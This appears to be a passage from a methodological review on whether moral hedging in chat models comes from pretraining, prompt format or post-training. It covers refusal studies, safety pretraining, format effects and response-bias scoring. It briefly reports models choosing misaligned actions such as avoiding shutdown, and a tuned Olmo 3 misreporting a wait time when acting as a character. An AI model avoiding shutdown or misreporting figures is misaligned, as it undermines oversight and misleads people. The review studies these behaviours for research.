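The best-known evidence that base models already behave like assistants concerns refusals. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing everything. These results are evidence against the assumption, held by many researchers in 2024, that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

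LLaMA 1 was the most informative of the three because Meta had collected its web data before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed not to know how to help. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models often resembled those of a chat model. The team also examined the models' internals and found that fine-tuning seemed to strengthen an existing refusal mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear.

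The percentages are rough. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that are worded differently and treats "I'm sorry, I don't know how" the same as an objection on principle. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. Three models are also too few to show how refusal depends on training data, especially since only one predates ChatGPT and it was less capable than the newer two.

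The prompts may also account for part of the gap between 48% and 90%, although the team changed them for sensible reasons. The Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its chat template, so the team altered the template. For LLaMA 1, they removed Vicuna's usual opening description of a helpful, polite AI assistant so that it would not influence the base model's answers.

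A follow-up comment under the post shows how large that part could be. It reports a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when given a plain dialogue prompt labeled "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the prompt also included Vicuna's description of the assistant. However, many of the refusals in the second case were claims that it was unable to help, and the model often wrote nonsense under the plain prompt.

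The commenters disagreed about the cause. One suspected that the developers had given their "base" models some safety training before release. Another suggested that filtering unsafe examples out of the training data had left few examples of compliance, but withdrew that explanation after considering LLaMA 1. Others thought refusal was a good prediction of what an assistant would do. One of them said a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". One of the post's authors later guessed that the models were drawing on ordinary sentences in which people say they can't help because they don't know how.

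Results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia make it unlikely that base models need chatbot transcripts to refuse. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which does not contain the phrase "as an AI language model", but a description of a polite assistant was enough to make it refuse every request. Transcripts may still explain why the newer base models' refusals sound so much like ChatGPT's. After publishing, the team learned from a comment by researcher Lawrence Chan that modern pretraining data may be filtered or partly synthetic, and they added this to their limitations.

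The refusal studies are useful here because they show that a base model can produce an evasive reply that many people thought only post-training could teach. They don't measure moral hedging, though. Refusing a harmful request is different from declining to judge a wrongful act, and a model may do one without the other. For example, it may refuse to explain how to poison a neighbor's dog but still call the poisoning cruel.

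### Safety and moral text added on purpose

Some researchers now deliberately include safety training in pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the risks. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses, then made those dialogues into articles about why the request was wrong. A base model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 44% of harmful prompts after standard pretraining and 11% after this treatment.

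The team also added the new material step by step and further fine-tuned the models on math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
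| The same, plus moral articles | 20.0% |

Removing harmful pages from the training data without replacing them made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Filtered base models may therefore be worse at recognizing wrongdoing, and a researcher could mistake this for hedging.

This kind of data could make a model either more or less likely to give moral verdicts. The articles plainly describe harmful acts as wrong, which should encourage verdicts. But the instructions for the refusal dialogues call for acknowledging the request "without personal judgment", and the rewriting instructions call for disclaimers before sensitive ideas. In one example, the original page describes a postcard of a lynching, and in the rewritten version a child asks why people did this. The parent begins by calling it "a very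 complex issue". The parent also says that the killers did very hurtful things, so the text does give a verdict, but a model that learned only the opening phrase would hedge about lynching.

A search for chat transcripts could miss these dialogues because the team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations such as "student" and "teacher".

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), used the same kinds of data but introduced them after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the data after 20% or 60% were the safest, and a model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. A list of a corpus's contents is therefore not enough to predict a base model's behavior, because the order matters too. The follow-up also offers some evidence that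 refusal data don't make a model evasive in general, since the models that saw the safety data earlier refused everyday requests slightly less often. However, those requests did not ask for moral judgments.

Pretraining text can change how a model acts as an assistant even when the text contains no dialogue. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the descriptions of AI in the pretraining data. They described high-stakes situations to each model and asked it to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. The standard base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was about AIs behaving well in similar situations, the rate fell to 9%. When the added documents were about AIs behaving badly instead, the rate was 51%.

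The differences partly persisted after SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs started out more misaligned than the standard model and ended up less so. Pretraining data can affect how a model responds to later training, and a difference between two base models may reverse after tuning. If hedging works the same way, a base model that hedges less than another could still become the more evasive assistant.

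Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. Other researchers now treat this as a separate step. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines it as training a pretrained model on documents with alignment-relevant content, usually before SFT and without any user or assistant formatting. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses it to teach a single moral value, compassion for animals. A model trained this way would look like a base model because it has never been trained on a chat template, even though its developer has already taught it a moral position. A study should therefore say what data the model was trained on before the checkpoint it calls "base".

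### Choosing a model and searching its data

A researcher who wants a base model that wasn't trained on chatbot text can use one from before ChatGPT. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists several families whose training corpora are public, including Pythia, GPT-Neo and RWKV-4, all trained on the Pile. Pythia has tuned versions at 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and RWKV-4 has them at 3 and 14 billion, so each can be paired with its base model. If such a base model gives verdicts on clear-cut scenarios and its tuned version hedges, chatbot text in pretraining cannot have made the difference look smaller than it is. However, these models are weak, so they may often fail to address the question, and results from them may not carry over to current models.

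Newer models with open data are more capable, and outsiders can check what they were trained on. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers meant to include paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, but by mistake also included the test questions of GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. The model's GPQA score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data arrived, so the developers didn't notice the mistake until outsiders inspected the published dataset. Moral scenarios could leak in the same way. MoralChoice has been public since 2023, and a base model that has seen its scenarios with their labels might give firm verdicts from memory. Researchers should search the training data for their test items or write new ones.

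Intermediate checkpoints let researchers test a model before the developer adds assistant data. Walsh and colleagues (2025) released thousands of them for OLMo 2 with *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and Olmo 3's are also public. If Olmo 3 rarely hedges at the end of the first stage but often hedges after midtraining, something in the midtraining data is the likely cause, even though both checkpoints count as base models. Checkpoints from the middle of a stage need more care because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, strongly affects how well an unfinished model performs. An early checkpoint may fail to answer for that reason alone.

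Olmo 3's developers also used a method that takes little compute to test a single dataset. They trained one copy of a checkpoint further on five billion tokens of the dataset mixed with five billion tokens of web text, and another copy on ten billion tokens of web text alone. Researchers could do the same with the Tülu 3 conversations and then ask both copies about clear-cut scenarios to see whether that dataset makes a base model hedge.

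The remaining option is to search the corpus for evasive moral answers. Šekrst used infini-gram, an index that counts exact strings in very large corpora. A researcher could look up phrases such as "there are many perspectives on this" or "it's not my place to judge", but the counts would mean little on their own, because a phrase like "it depends" also appears in recipes and other text unrelated to ethics. It would be more useful to find passages that pose a clear-cut moral question and label a random sample of the answers with the same categories used for the model's replies. This would give a no-verdict rate for the corpus to compare with the base model's.

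The search should also cover evasions written by people. Pythia's refusals cannot have come from the chatbot phrase that Šekrst looked for, because the Pile does not contain it. They may have come instead from ordinary apologies, as one author suspected, written by millions of people who said they couldn't help. Moral hedging could have a similar source, such as advice columnists who avoid taking sides or officials who decline to comment, and a search for chatbot phrases would miss it.

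## Prompting both versions so that they can be compared

A base model needs surrounding text before it will treat a moral question as something to answer, and that text can itself cause or prevent hedging. A tuned model needs much less of it. If the two models get different prompts, a difference in hedging may come from the prompts instead of the training, but a shared prompt will probably be in a format that doesn't suit at least one of them. Researchers therefore have to test each model in more than one format and measure how much the format affects hedging.

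### What each format adds to the question

| Format | How it presents the question about the beaten child |
|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | "Beating a child for spilling milk is" |
| Question with an answer cue | The question, then "Answer:" on a new line |
| Worked examples | Several other questions with their answers, then the question and "Answer:" |
| Plain dialogue | The question after the label "User", then the label "Assistant" |
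| Official chat template | The question inside the tuned model's own markers, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn |

An unfinished sentence suits a base model best, because the model has learned to continue text. But the sentence also limits the answer. After "Beating a child for spilling milk is", the next word will often be an adjective, and only a few adjectives, such as "controversial", express a hedge. A low hedging rate in this format may mean only that few hedges fit the sentence.

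The wording of the sentence can also affect a model's answers. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence about the first character, such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". On average, "thinks" made the models favor the original location more than "looks for" did, and people showed a shift of similar size. In a moral study, changing "This was" to "Most people would say this was" could also change the answers.

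Trott and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same sentences. Larger models were more accurate, but instruction tuning made no reliable difference after controlling for size and amount of training text. Tuned models can therefore sometimes handle plain text, although average accuracy was only 56%, so many models of both kinds did badly. The researchers also gave the tuned models the task as a question, which is closer to how they were trained. They did not do this with the base models, so the study cannot show whether a question would have affected the accuracy of both kinds equally.

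A question followed by "Answer:" looks like part of a quiz or exam, where answers are usually short. A base model may give a verdict and then write the next question. The researcher can cut the text off where that question begins, but cutting at the first line break could also remove a caveat.

Pronouns cause a less obvious problem. In most of its experiments, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* stated a user's wrong opinion as "I believe the answer is (B)". For the comparison with a base model, the researchers changed this to "The answer is (B)". They reasoned that a base model doesn't consistently treat "I" as the user and "you" as the model, because models learn that convention in post-training. Both models got the new wording, the tuned model inside its chat template and the base model as plain text.

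The two versions therefore received the same wording in different formats. The model components that retrieve an answer had almost the same average effect in both versions (0.118 and 0.117), which suggests that the difference in format had a limited effect on the comparison. It also means that the larger effect of the opinion-carrying components in the tuned model was not part of a general increase. Removing "I believe" made the base model's results harder to interpret, however, because the model could treat "The answer is (B)" as a line from an answer key rather than as a person's opinion to defer to.

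Using the word "you" in a prompt can change a moral question even more. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. The researchers asked six tuned models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it and whether "you" would. The models almost always said that reporting is right, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. Their answers about "you" were close to their answers about what is right.

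A base model might read "Do you report it in that situation?" as a survey question for an ordinary person and answer for people in general. The tuned model would then look more principled only because the base model took "you" to mean someone else. The study does not test this. Its analysis of post-training compares instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned versions of Olmo, all of which have had post-training. Its prompts also ask for a JSON object with a yes or no and a reason, which a base model may not produce without examples.

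A plain dialogue adds a character who answers. The label "Assistant" may already suggest a chatbot, and a fuller description of the character can have a large effect, as it did on Pythia's refusals. Researchers can test for this effect by changing only the character. If a base model condemns the beating when the label is "Grandmother" but describes several perspectives when it is "AI assistant", the hedging comes from how the model portrays assistants.

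The official template can add text that the researcher didn't write. Reblitz-Richardson notes that if the researcher doesn't supply a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Olmo 3's template inserts a default one. Researchers should inspect the complete text that the model receives. The template's markers may also be unfamiliar to a base model and cause it to produce nonsense, as happened with Gemma 2 in the study of refusals.

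Formats also differ in how much the model can write before its verdict. Reblitz-Richardson found that Meta's tuned Llama-3.1 gave the norm-breaking option a probability 0.350 lower when it had to reason about what was at stake than when it had to restate the situation under the same length limit. If only one version in a matched pair can reason before its verdict, the comparison partly measures the effect of reasoning.

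Length limits can also make a model appear to hedge. The same study gave models up to 512 tokens to reason, and Llama-3.1 finished in 90% of runs but Olmo 3 in only 8%. The study still got an answer because it then forced a choice. In a free-text study, a reply cut off halfway through a list of considerations would look like a hedge. Tuned models tend to write longer replies, so a tight limit would affect them more.

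### Worked examples can teach a model to commit or to hedge

Examples are the usual way to get a base model to answer, but they do not always work. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas without a clear right answer, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike because a friend cooked it. The paper mainly studied tuned models, but also tried the base versions of Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

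The researchers had told the tuned models to reply "Action 1" or "Action 2". That prompt didn't work on the base models, so they tried at least 20 others for each model. The best one contained four worked examples. Even so, Llama-2-70B answered "Action 1" to all 30 test dilemmas, and Mixtral repeated the prompt. Only Llama-3-70B could do the task.

Both failures could mislead a study of hedging. Llama-2-70B gave a verdict every time, so a simple scorer would record no hedging, but its verdicts may not have depended on the dilemmas. Mixtral's base version gave no verdicts because the prompt had not got it to attempt the task. Its tuned version declined to choose in many cases, calling them challenging, and answered only about 75% of the dilemmas even after the researchers told it that it must choose. Someone who only counted missing verdicts would find both Mixtral versions evasive and might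 wrongly blame pretraining.

In the successful comparison, Chiu and colleagues found that the tuned Llama-3-70B favored actions associated with joy and optimism more than the base version did, while most other preferences were similar. They suggest RLHF caused the difference, because human raters tend to like optimistic replies. But the base version's prompt also described a chatbot that helps with dilemmas, used chat-template markers and included the four examples. In one example a park ranger confronts campers who are damaging a restricted area, and in another a scientist abandons a promising drug with severe side effects. These examples could have influenced which values the base model favored. Giving the tuned model the same prompt would have shown whether the examples mattered.

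A model shown examples that always pick an action also learns to pick one, just as it would learn to hedge from examples that always answer "it depends." Suppose a base model gives no verdict on 3% of clear-cut scenarios after examples that pick an action, and on 50% after examples that hedge. The model can evidently write both kinds of answer, and neither percentage is its natural rate of hedging.

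Mixing direct and hedged answers in the examples does not solve the problem. A prompt that includes a direct condemnation of theft and a hedged answer about euthanasia shows the model the distinction that the study is meant to test. Examples about cooking or grammar reveal less of that distinction, although a direct answer about cooking may still encourage a direct answer about cruelty. Using several sets of examples with both models at least shows how much the hedging rate varies with the examples.

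The choice of prompt can also bias the result. If researchers try 20 prompts and keep the one that produces the clearest verdicts, they select for a low hedging rate. They can instead choose the prompt that most often gets the model to address the question, whether or not it reaches a verdict, and make that choice using scenarios that they leave out of the final test.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), the best-known study of prompting base models with examples, Lin and colleagues placed a description of an assistant and three fixed examples before each request. Without further training, base models gave replies that AI judges rated about as highly as those of some tuned models. The researchers also compared which next token the base and tuned versions ranked first at each point in a reply. The two versions agreed at most points, and the tokens where they differed were mostly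 stylistic, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers.

That result matters for hedging because openings such as "This is a complex issue" are partly a matter of style. Post-training might change only a few token choices and still turn many verdicts into hedges, because the rest of a reply depends on how it begins. Lin and colleagues did not test this on moral questions. Their method also has a drawback for studying the causes of hedging, because examples written in an assistant's style may make the base model more cautious.

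Zhao and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that the method still trailed instruction tuning on a conversation benchmark, especially with more capable base models. Llama-2-70B's failure on everyday dilemmas also suggests that a base model can write fluent assistant-style replies after a few examples and still be unable to choose between two actions on their merits.

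### A format check that reversed a result

*Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson's study of whether models act against their own moral judgment, shows how much a careful comparison can depend on format. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait. The true average is 38 minutes, but reporting less than 30 would bring a bonus that pays for Dana's job. The tuned Olmo 3 judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when told "You are Dana", it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 samples.

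Each scenario has a matching version that replaces the incentive with mundane details and keeps the same options. A positive gap means the model gives the norm-breaking option more probability when acting than when judging. In the plain-text format, the prompt gives the scenario and the lettered options, then ends just before the letter of the answer. The study tested the base model only in this format and the tuned model in both this format and its chat template.

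| Olmo 3 version and format | Gap with no incentive | Gap with an incentive | Increase due to the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| Tuned, plain text | −0.038 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.055 | 0.084 | 0.030 |

The result in the chat template indicates that the tuned model's apparent extra caution in plain text is an artifact of the format. When there is nothing to gain, the gap in plain text falls from 0.024 in the base model to −0.038 in the tuned one, so the tuned model appears to behave better than its own judgment requires. In the chat template, the tuned model's gap is 0.055, the same sign as the base model's. Reblitz-Richardson had written down in advance which result would indicate real caution and which would indicate an artifact.

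The rows use different sets of scenarios, so their signs are more informative than their exact sizes. The chat-template row covers 136 scenarios selected partly because the tuned model's own actions in them were mixed or broke the norm, which inflates the gap. That selection does not explain the reversal, because the SFT checkpoint also showed it when the study used the same scenarios in both formats. Across a larger set of 586 scenarios not selected by the model's actions, the final model's gap in its template was still positive, at 0.039.

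The effect of the incentive is harder to interpret. On the 192 scenarios that both versions could handle in plain text, the incentive increased the gap by 0.018 in the base model and by 0.046 in the tuned one. Under the study's rule, also fixed in advance, this counts as a widening. But Reblitz-Richardson does not rely on it, because the tuned model's figure comes from the format that had just proved misleading. The difference between the two increases also becomes too uncertain to distinguish from zero after an adjustment for how sharply each model's probabilities favor one option over another.

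Plain text also often kept the tuned model from answering. The study required a model to give at least half of its probability to the option letters. The base model did so in 359 of 397 scenarios, but the tuned model did so in only 242. The missing probability went mainly to the token that ends a chat turn, not to refusals or hedges. In a free-text study, this would produce empty replies, which a careless scorer might count as evasion.

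Describing the same prompts as an internal safety evaluation had a much smaller effect, lowering the gap with no incentive by only about 0.01. The effect of format was also smaller in the other tuned models than in Olmo 3. Plain text lowered the gap by 0.015 to 0.024 at three stages of Tulu 3 and by 0.002 in Meta's model, a change not distinguishable from zero.

The study does not measure hedging, because the gap tracks only the norm-breaking option. Most scenarios also offer a neutral option, such as asking for an extension of Dana's deadline, so the study cannot separate avoiding the choice from keeping the norm. It also lacks a fourth condition, the base model in a chat format, so it can show that the format affects the tuned model but not whether it would affect the base model in the same way.

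### Testing both models in both formats

The complete design has four cells, with the base and tuned models each tested in a plain format and a chat format. The scenarios, wording, examples, sampling settings and length limits are the same in all four. Suppose the no-verdict rates on clear-cut scenarios are as follows.

| | Plain format | Chat format | Effect of changing the format |
|---|---|---|---|
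| Base model | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Tuned model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Effect of changing the weights | 15 points | 15 points | |

The usual comparison puts the base model in plain text against the tuned model in a chat format, and gives a difference of 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. In the full table, changing from plain text to the chat format adds 25 of those points for either model. Replacing the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the tuned model's adds the other 15 in either format. A researcher with only the two cells from the usual comparison might attribute all 40 points to post-training.

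Post-training cannot have caused the base model's rise from 5% to 30%, so the model must have learned during pretraining to hedge when the text looks like a chat. The pretraining and prompt-format explanations can therefore both account for the same 25-point rise.

The next set of invented rates has the same total difference but cannot be divided in this way.

| | Plain format | Chat format | Effect of changing the format |
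|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Tuned model | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Effect of changing the weights | 5 points | 35 points | |

Starting from the base model in plain text, a researcher could change the format first, which adds 5 points, and then the weights, which adds 35. If the researcher changes the weights first, that adds 5 points, and changing the format then adds 35. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much each change contributed. Averaging them would give 20 points each, which doesn't match the effect in any row or column.

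The difference between the two format effects is called the interaction. If H is the no-verdict rate, then:

Interaction = (H for tuned in chat − H for tuned in plain) − (H for base in chat − H for base in plain)

The difference is 25 − 25 = 0 in the first table. In the second it is 35 − 5 = 30, so 30 of the 40 points appear only when the tuned weights and the chat format are combined. The natural interpretation is that post-training taught the model to hedge in chats. Removing the chat format would hide most of the hedging, but the training would still be part of its cause.

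Whether model and format interact can depend on the scale. The first table shows no interaction in percentage points, but changing the format multiplies the odds of hedging (the rate of hedging divided by the rate of not hedging) by about 8 for the base model and about 3 for the tuned model. Percentage points are easier to interpret when the question is how many more replies lack a verdict, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

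An interaction is also harder to estimate than a simple difference, because it combines the random error of four rates. With 200 scenarios and one reply per scenario in each cell, the estimate of zero in the first table would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, assuming independent errors. A study of that size could detect the 30-point interaction in the second table but could easily miss a 5-point one. Using the same scenarios in every cell usually reduces the error, and adding scenarios reduces it further.

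If the base model produces nonsense in the official chat template, a plain dialogue between "User" and "Assistant" can be used for both models. The tuned model should then also have a fifth test in its official template, since that is how people normally use it. If its hedging rate is 20% in the plain dialogue and 45% in the template, the template's markers or the default system prompt affect hedging, and a comparison based on the dialogue alone would miss this.

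Each cell also needs a count of replies that fail to address the question. If the base model addresses 90% of scenarios in plain text but only 40% in a chat format, its two hedging rates come from different sets of scenarios, and the chat set may include only the easiest ones. Comparing only the scenarios that all four cells address reduces this problem, but the result then applies only to those scenarios. Clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios should have separate calculations, because a chat format might increase hedging on euthanasia without affecting answers about the beaten child.

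### Why not test each model only in its natural format?

One could object that half of these tests are artificial, because tuned models are normally used with a template and base models aren't designed for one. On this view, a fair comparison would test each model in the format where it works best.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends reading every tuned model in its own template and treats plain-text results from such a model as evidence about the format. This is the right approach for describing how a chatbot behaves. The four-cell design also uses the tuned model's chat result to measure what users see, and the other three cells help explain that result. Without them, the model and the format always change together, so even a very large sample could not separate their effects.

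A base model has no single natural format for a moral question, because its answer depends on the kind of document it is continuing. If a researcher picks an exam format because the base model answers clearly in it, that choice has already influenced the hedging rate.

The objection is stronger when an unfamiliar format makes a model fail. If a tuned model returns empty replies in plain text, a comparison in that format provides little evidence about its moral answers. The researcher should then leave out that combination of model and format, and not claim to have separated the effect of format from the effect of weights. Three working combinations still give one estimate of each effect, but they cannot show whether the two interact.

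Another option is to compare only checkpoints that share a template. Reblitz-Richardson did this by testing checkpoints from the stages of Olmo 3's post-training on the 586 scenarios. With no incentive, the gap between acting and judging was 0.021 after SFT, 0.033 after DPO and 0.039 after reinforcement learning. Every checkpoint had learned the template, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain the increase. But the first checkpoint comes after SFT, so it would already include any hedging from the base model or from SFT.

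## Scoring answers without mistaking response bias for hedging

Response biases pull models toward an answer because of its wording, label or position, regardless of what the question asks. For example, a model that favors the word "no" may give that answer both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes it. A researcher who averages the two answers will mistake this bias for hedging.

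Researchers use three readouts, or ways of recording an answer.

| Readout | What the researcher records | What happens to a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-option probabilities | The probability of each option, such as "yes" and "no", as the next token | It disappears, because the calculation ignores all other tokens |
| Forced choice in generated text | The option that the model writes | The instructions forbid it, or the researcher discards it as invalid |
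| Free text | A label that a person or a judge model gives to the whole reply | It gets a label of its own |

The first readout usually compares only the listed options, so the score for "yes" is p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)). Suppose a researcher asks whether it was wrong to beat a child for spilling milk. A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.01, and most of the rest goes to "This", the start of "This is a sensitive subject." The score is 75%, which looks like moderate condemnation, although the model would almost always have hedged. Researchers can catch this problem by also reporting the total probability of the two options, here 0.04. But a low total isn't enough to identify hedging, because a base model that was about to write another exam question would also give both words a low probability.

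A forced choice in generated text has a similar problem, because researchers often drop replies that fit no option, as the MoralChoice team did.

### Why the first token can disagree with the full answer

Tuned models often write something before their answer, so the first token may be a poor guide to it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C* by giving six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues. For each question, they compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option given in the model's written reply, as identified by a trained classifier. The two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, compared with 13.3% for the largest.

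Refusals caused much of the mismatch, even though the survey listed "Refused" as an option and the first-token score could select it. The smallest Llama 2 model also refused every question in the "moral scenario" section of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A first-token score still assigns an answer to each question, so a researcher who used only that score would have missed these refusals.

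Worked examples caused a different error. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer "C", first-token scoring selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. Base models often need worked examples, so this bias could easily affect a comparison of matched pairs.

These models are old, but a follow-up had consistent results. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that tuned models' written answers changed less than their first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt. The exception was Mistral, whose two kinds of answer mostly matched and were about equally stable.

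*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on math problems. The base model spread its probability over several first tokens, while the tuned model put nearly all of it on one. The researchers made each model begin with less likely tokens. The base model's accuracy fell from 70% with its most likely first token to 55% with its twentieth most likely, but the tuned model's accuracy barely changed. A tuned model's strong preference for one opening may therefore reveal little about its final answer, although nobody has shown this for moral questions.

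The first-token readout may work better for base models, at least after a cue such as "Answer:", because they are less likely to begin with a polite preamble. Using it for both versions could therefore give accurate results for the base model but not for the tuned one.

### Base models that look undecided or decided for the wrong reason

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) shows how option probabilities can mislead. The researchers gave each model one elected politician's answers to 60 questions from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, then had it predict that politician's "yes" or "no" to another question. They repeated this for 192 politicians and seven target questions, which gave 1,222 usable predictions per model.

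| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation | Predictions of "yes" | Predictions of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 points | 860 | 362 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 50.4% | 41.0 points | 651 | 571 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 0 | 1,222 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 9.9% | 24.8 points | 66 | 1,156 |

The two Llama versions have similar averages, but their probabilities are spread very differently. With an average near 50%, the standard deviation can't exceed about 50 points, so the tuned model's standard deviation of 41 means that most of its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The base model's probabilities mostly stayed near the middle. A researcher might call the base model undecided and conclude that tuning made its answers more decisive.

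The base model probably gave middling probabilities because it failed to use the politicians' earlier answers. It predicted 54.5% of their answers correctly on average, less than the 61.6% that always choosing the more common answer would get. The tuned model got 83.9% right. The middling probabilities can't show that the base model was withholding an opinion, because it was never asked for one.

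The OLMo base model gave the same answer to every question, which made it look completely decided. This pattern disappeared when the researchers shortened the list of examples, so something about the long prompt probably caused it, rather than a political view. If the questions had asked whether various acts were acceptable, the model's answers would have looked like firm moral condemnation.

The examples were still necessary because, without them, the base models usually did not have "yes" or "no" among their ten most likely next tokens. Examples with random answers stabilized the scores about as well as examples with the politicians' real answers, especially in smaller models. Haller and colleagues infer that the models were learning more about which words count as answers than about what the politicians believed.

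Stable scores can also mislead. When the researchers reworded the target questions, the bias score varied by 4.3 points for the Llama 70B base model and 14.5 for the tuned one. A model whose probabilities always stay near the middle will produce stable scores whether or not it understands the question.

### How Huang separates the verdict from the word and its position

If a model answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer only with yes or no", the answer may reflect disapproval of the act, a bias toward the word "no", a bias toward the last option, or some combination of these. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some of them tested at several reasoning settings. The study ran about 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for a greater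 benefit and keeping the rule.

The first step is to ask about the same course of action twice, changing only "approve" to "oppose". A consistent model that says "yes" to one question should say "no" to the other. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" is. Huang then calculates:

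z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 for always rejecting the course of action to 1 for always endorsing it. The bias b measures how much the model's endorsement depends on whether "yes" or "no" expresses it. It is positive when the model favors the word "yes" and negative when it favors "no".

Suppose p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.9. When asked whether it approves of a course of action, the model answers "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80%. When asked whether it opposes the same course, it answers "no" 90% of the time. Then z = 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1 and b = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The model leans slightly toward the course but strongly favors answering "no". A researcher would report 20% endorsement using only the first question, or 90% using only the second.

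A model that answers at random has p₊ = p₋ = 0.5, so both z and b are 0. Neither of the two models has hedged. They have almost the same z, and only b shows that one of them is responding to the word.

The second step reverses the order of the printed options to separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position. Let d₁ be the value of b when "yes" comes first and d₂ its value when "no" comes first. A pull toward a word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull toward a position changes sign, so half the sum, (d₁ + d₂) / 2, gives the word effect and half the difference, (d₁ − d₂) / 2, gives the position effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the option printed last, and most of the apparent moral rejection came from the format.

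This still doesn't separate the word from the verdict, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative answer. In the third step, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The study independently varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which letter meant yes, and which option came first. Across the eight combinations, a preference for the affirmative verdict remained, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

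GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a word effect of only −0.03 but a verdict attachment of +0.42. It would have passed a test that only reversed the question and the order of the words. An opposite pull toward the word "no" may have hidden the effect in the yes/no version. The size of the effect also depends on the wording. When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, verdict attachment fell to +0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero, and a pull toward "no" of −0.29 appeared.

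### Checking the stance without a yes/no answer

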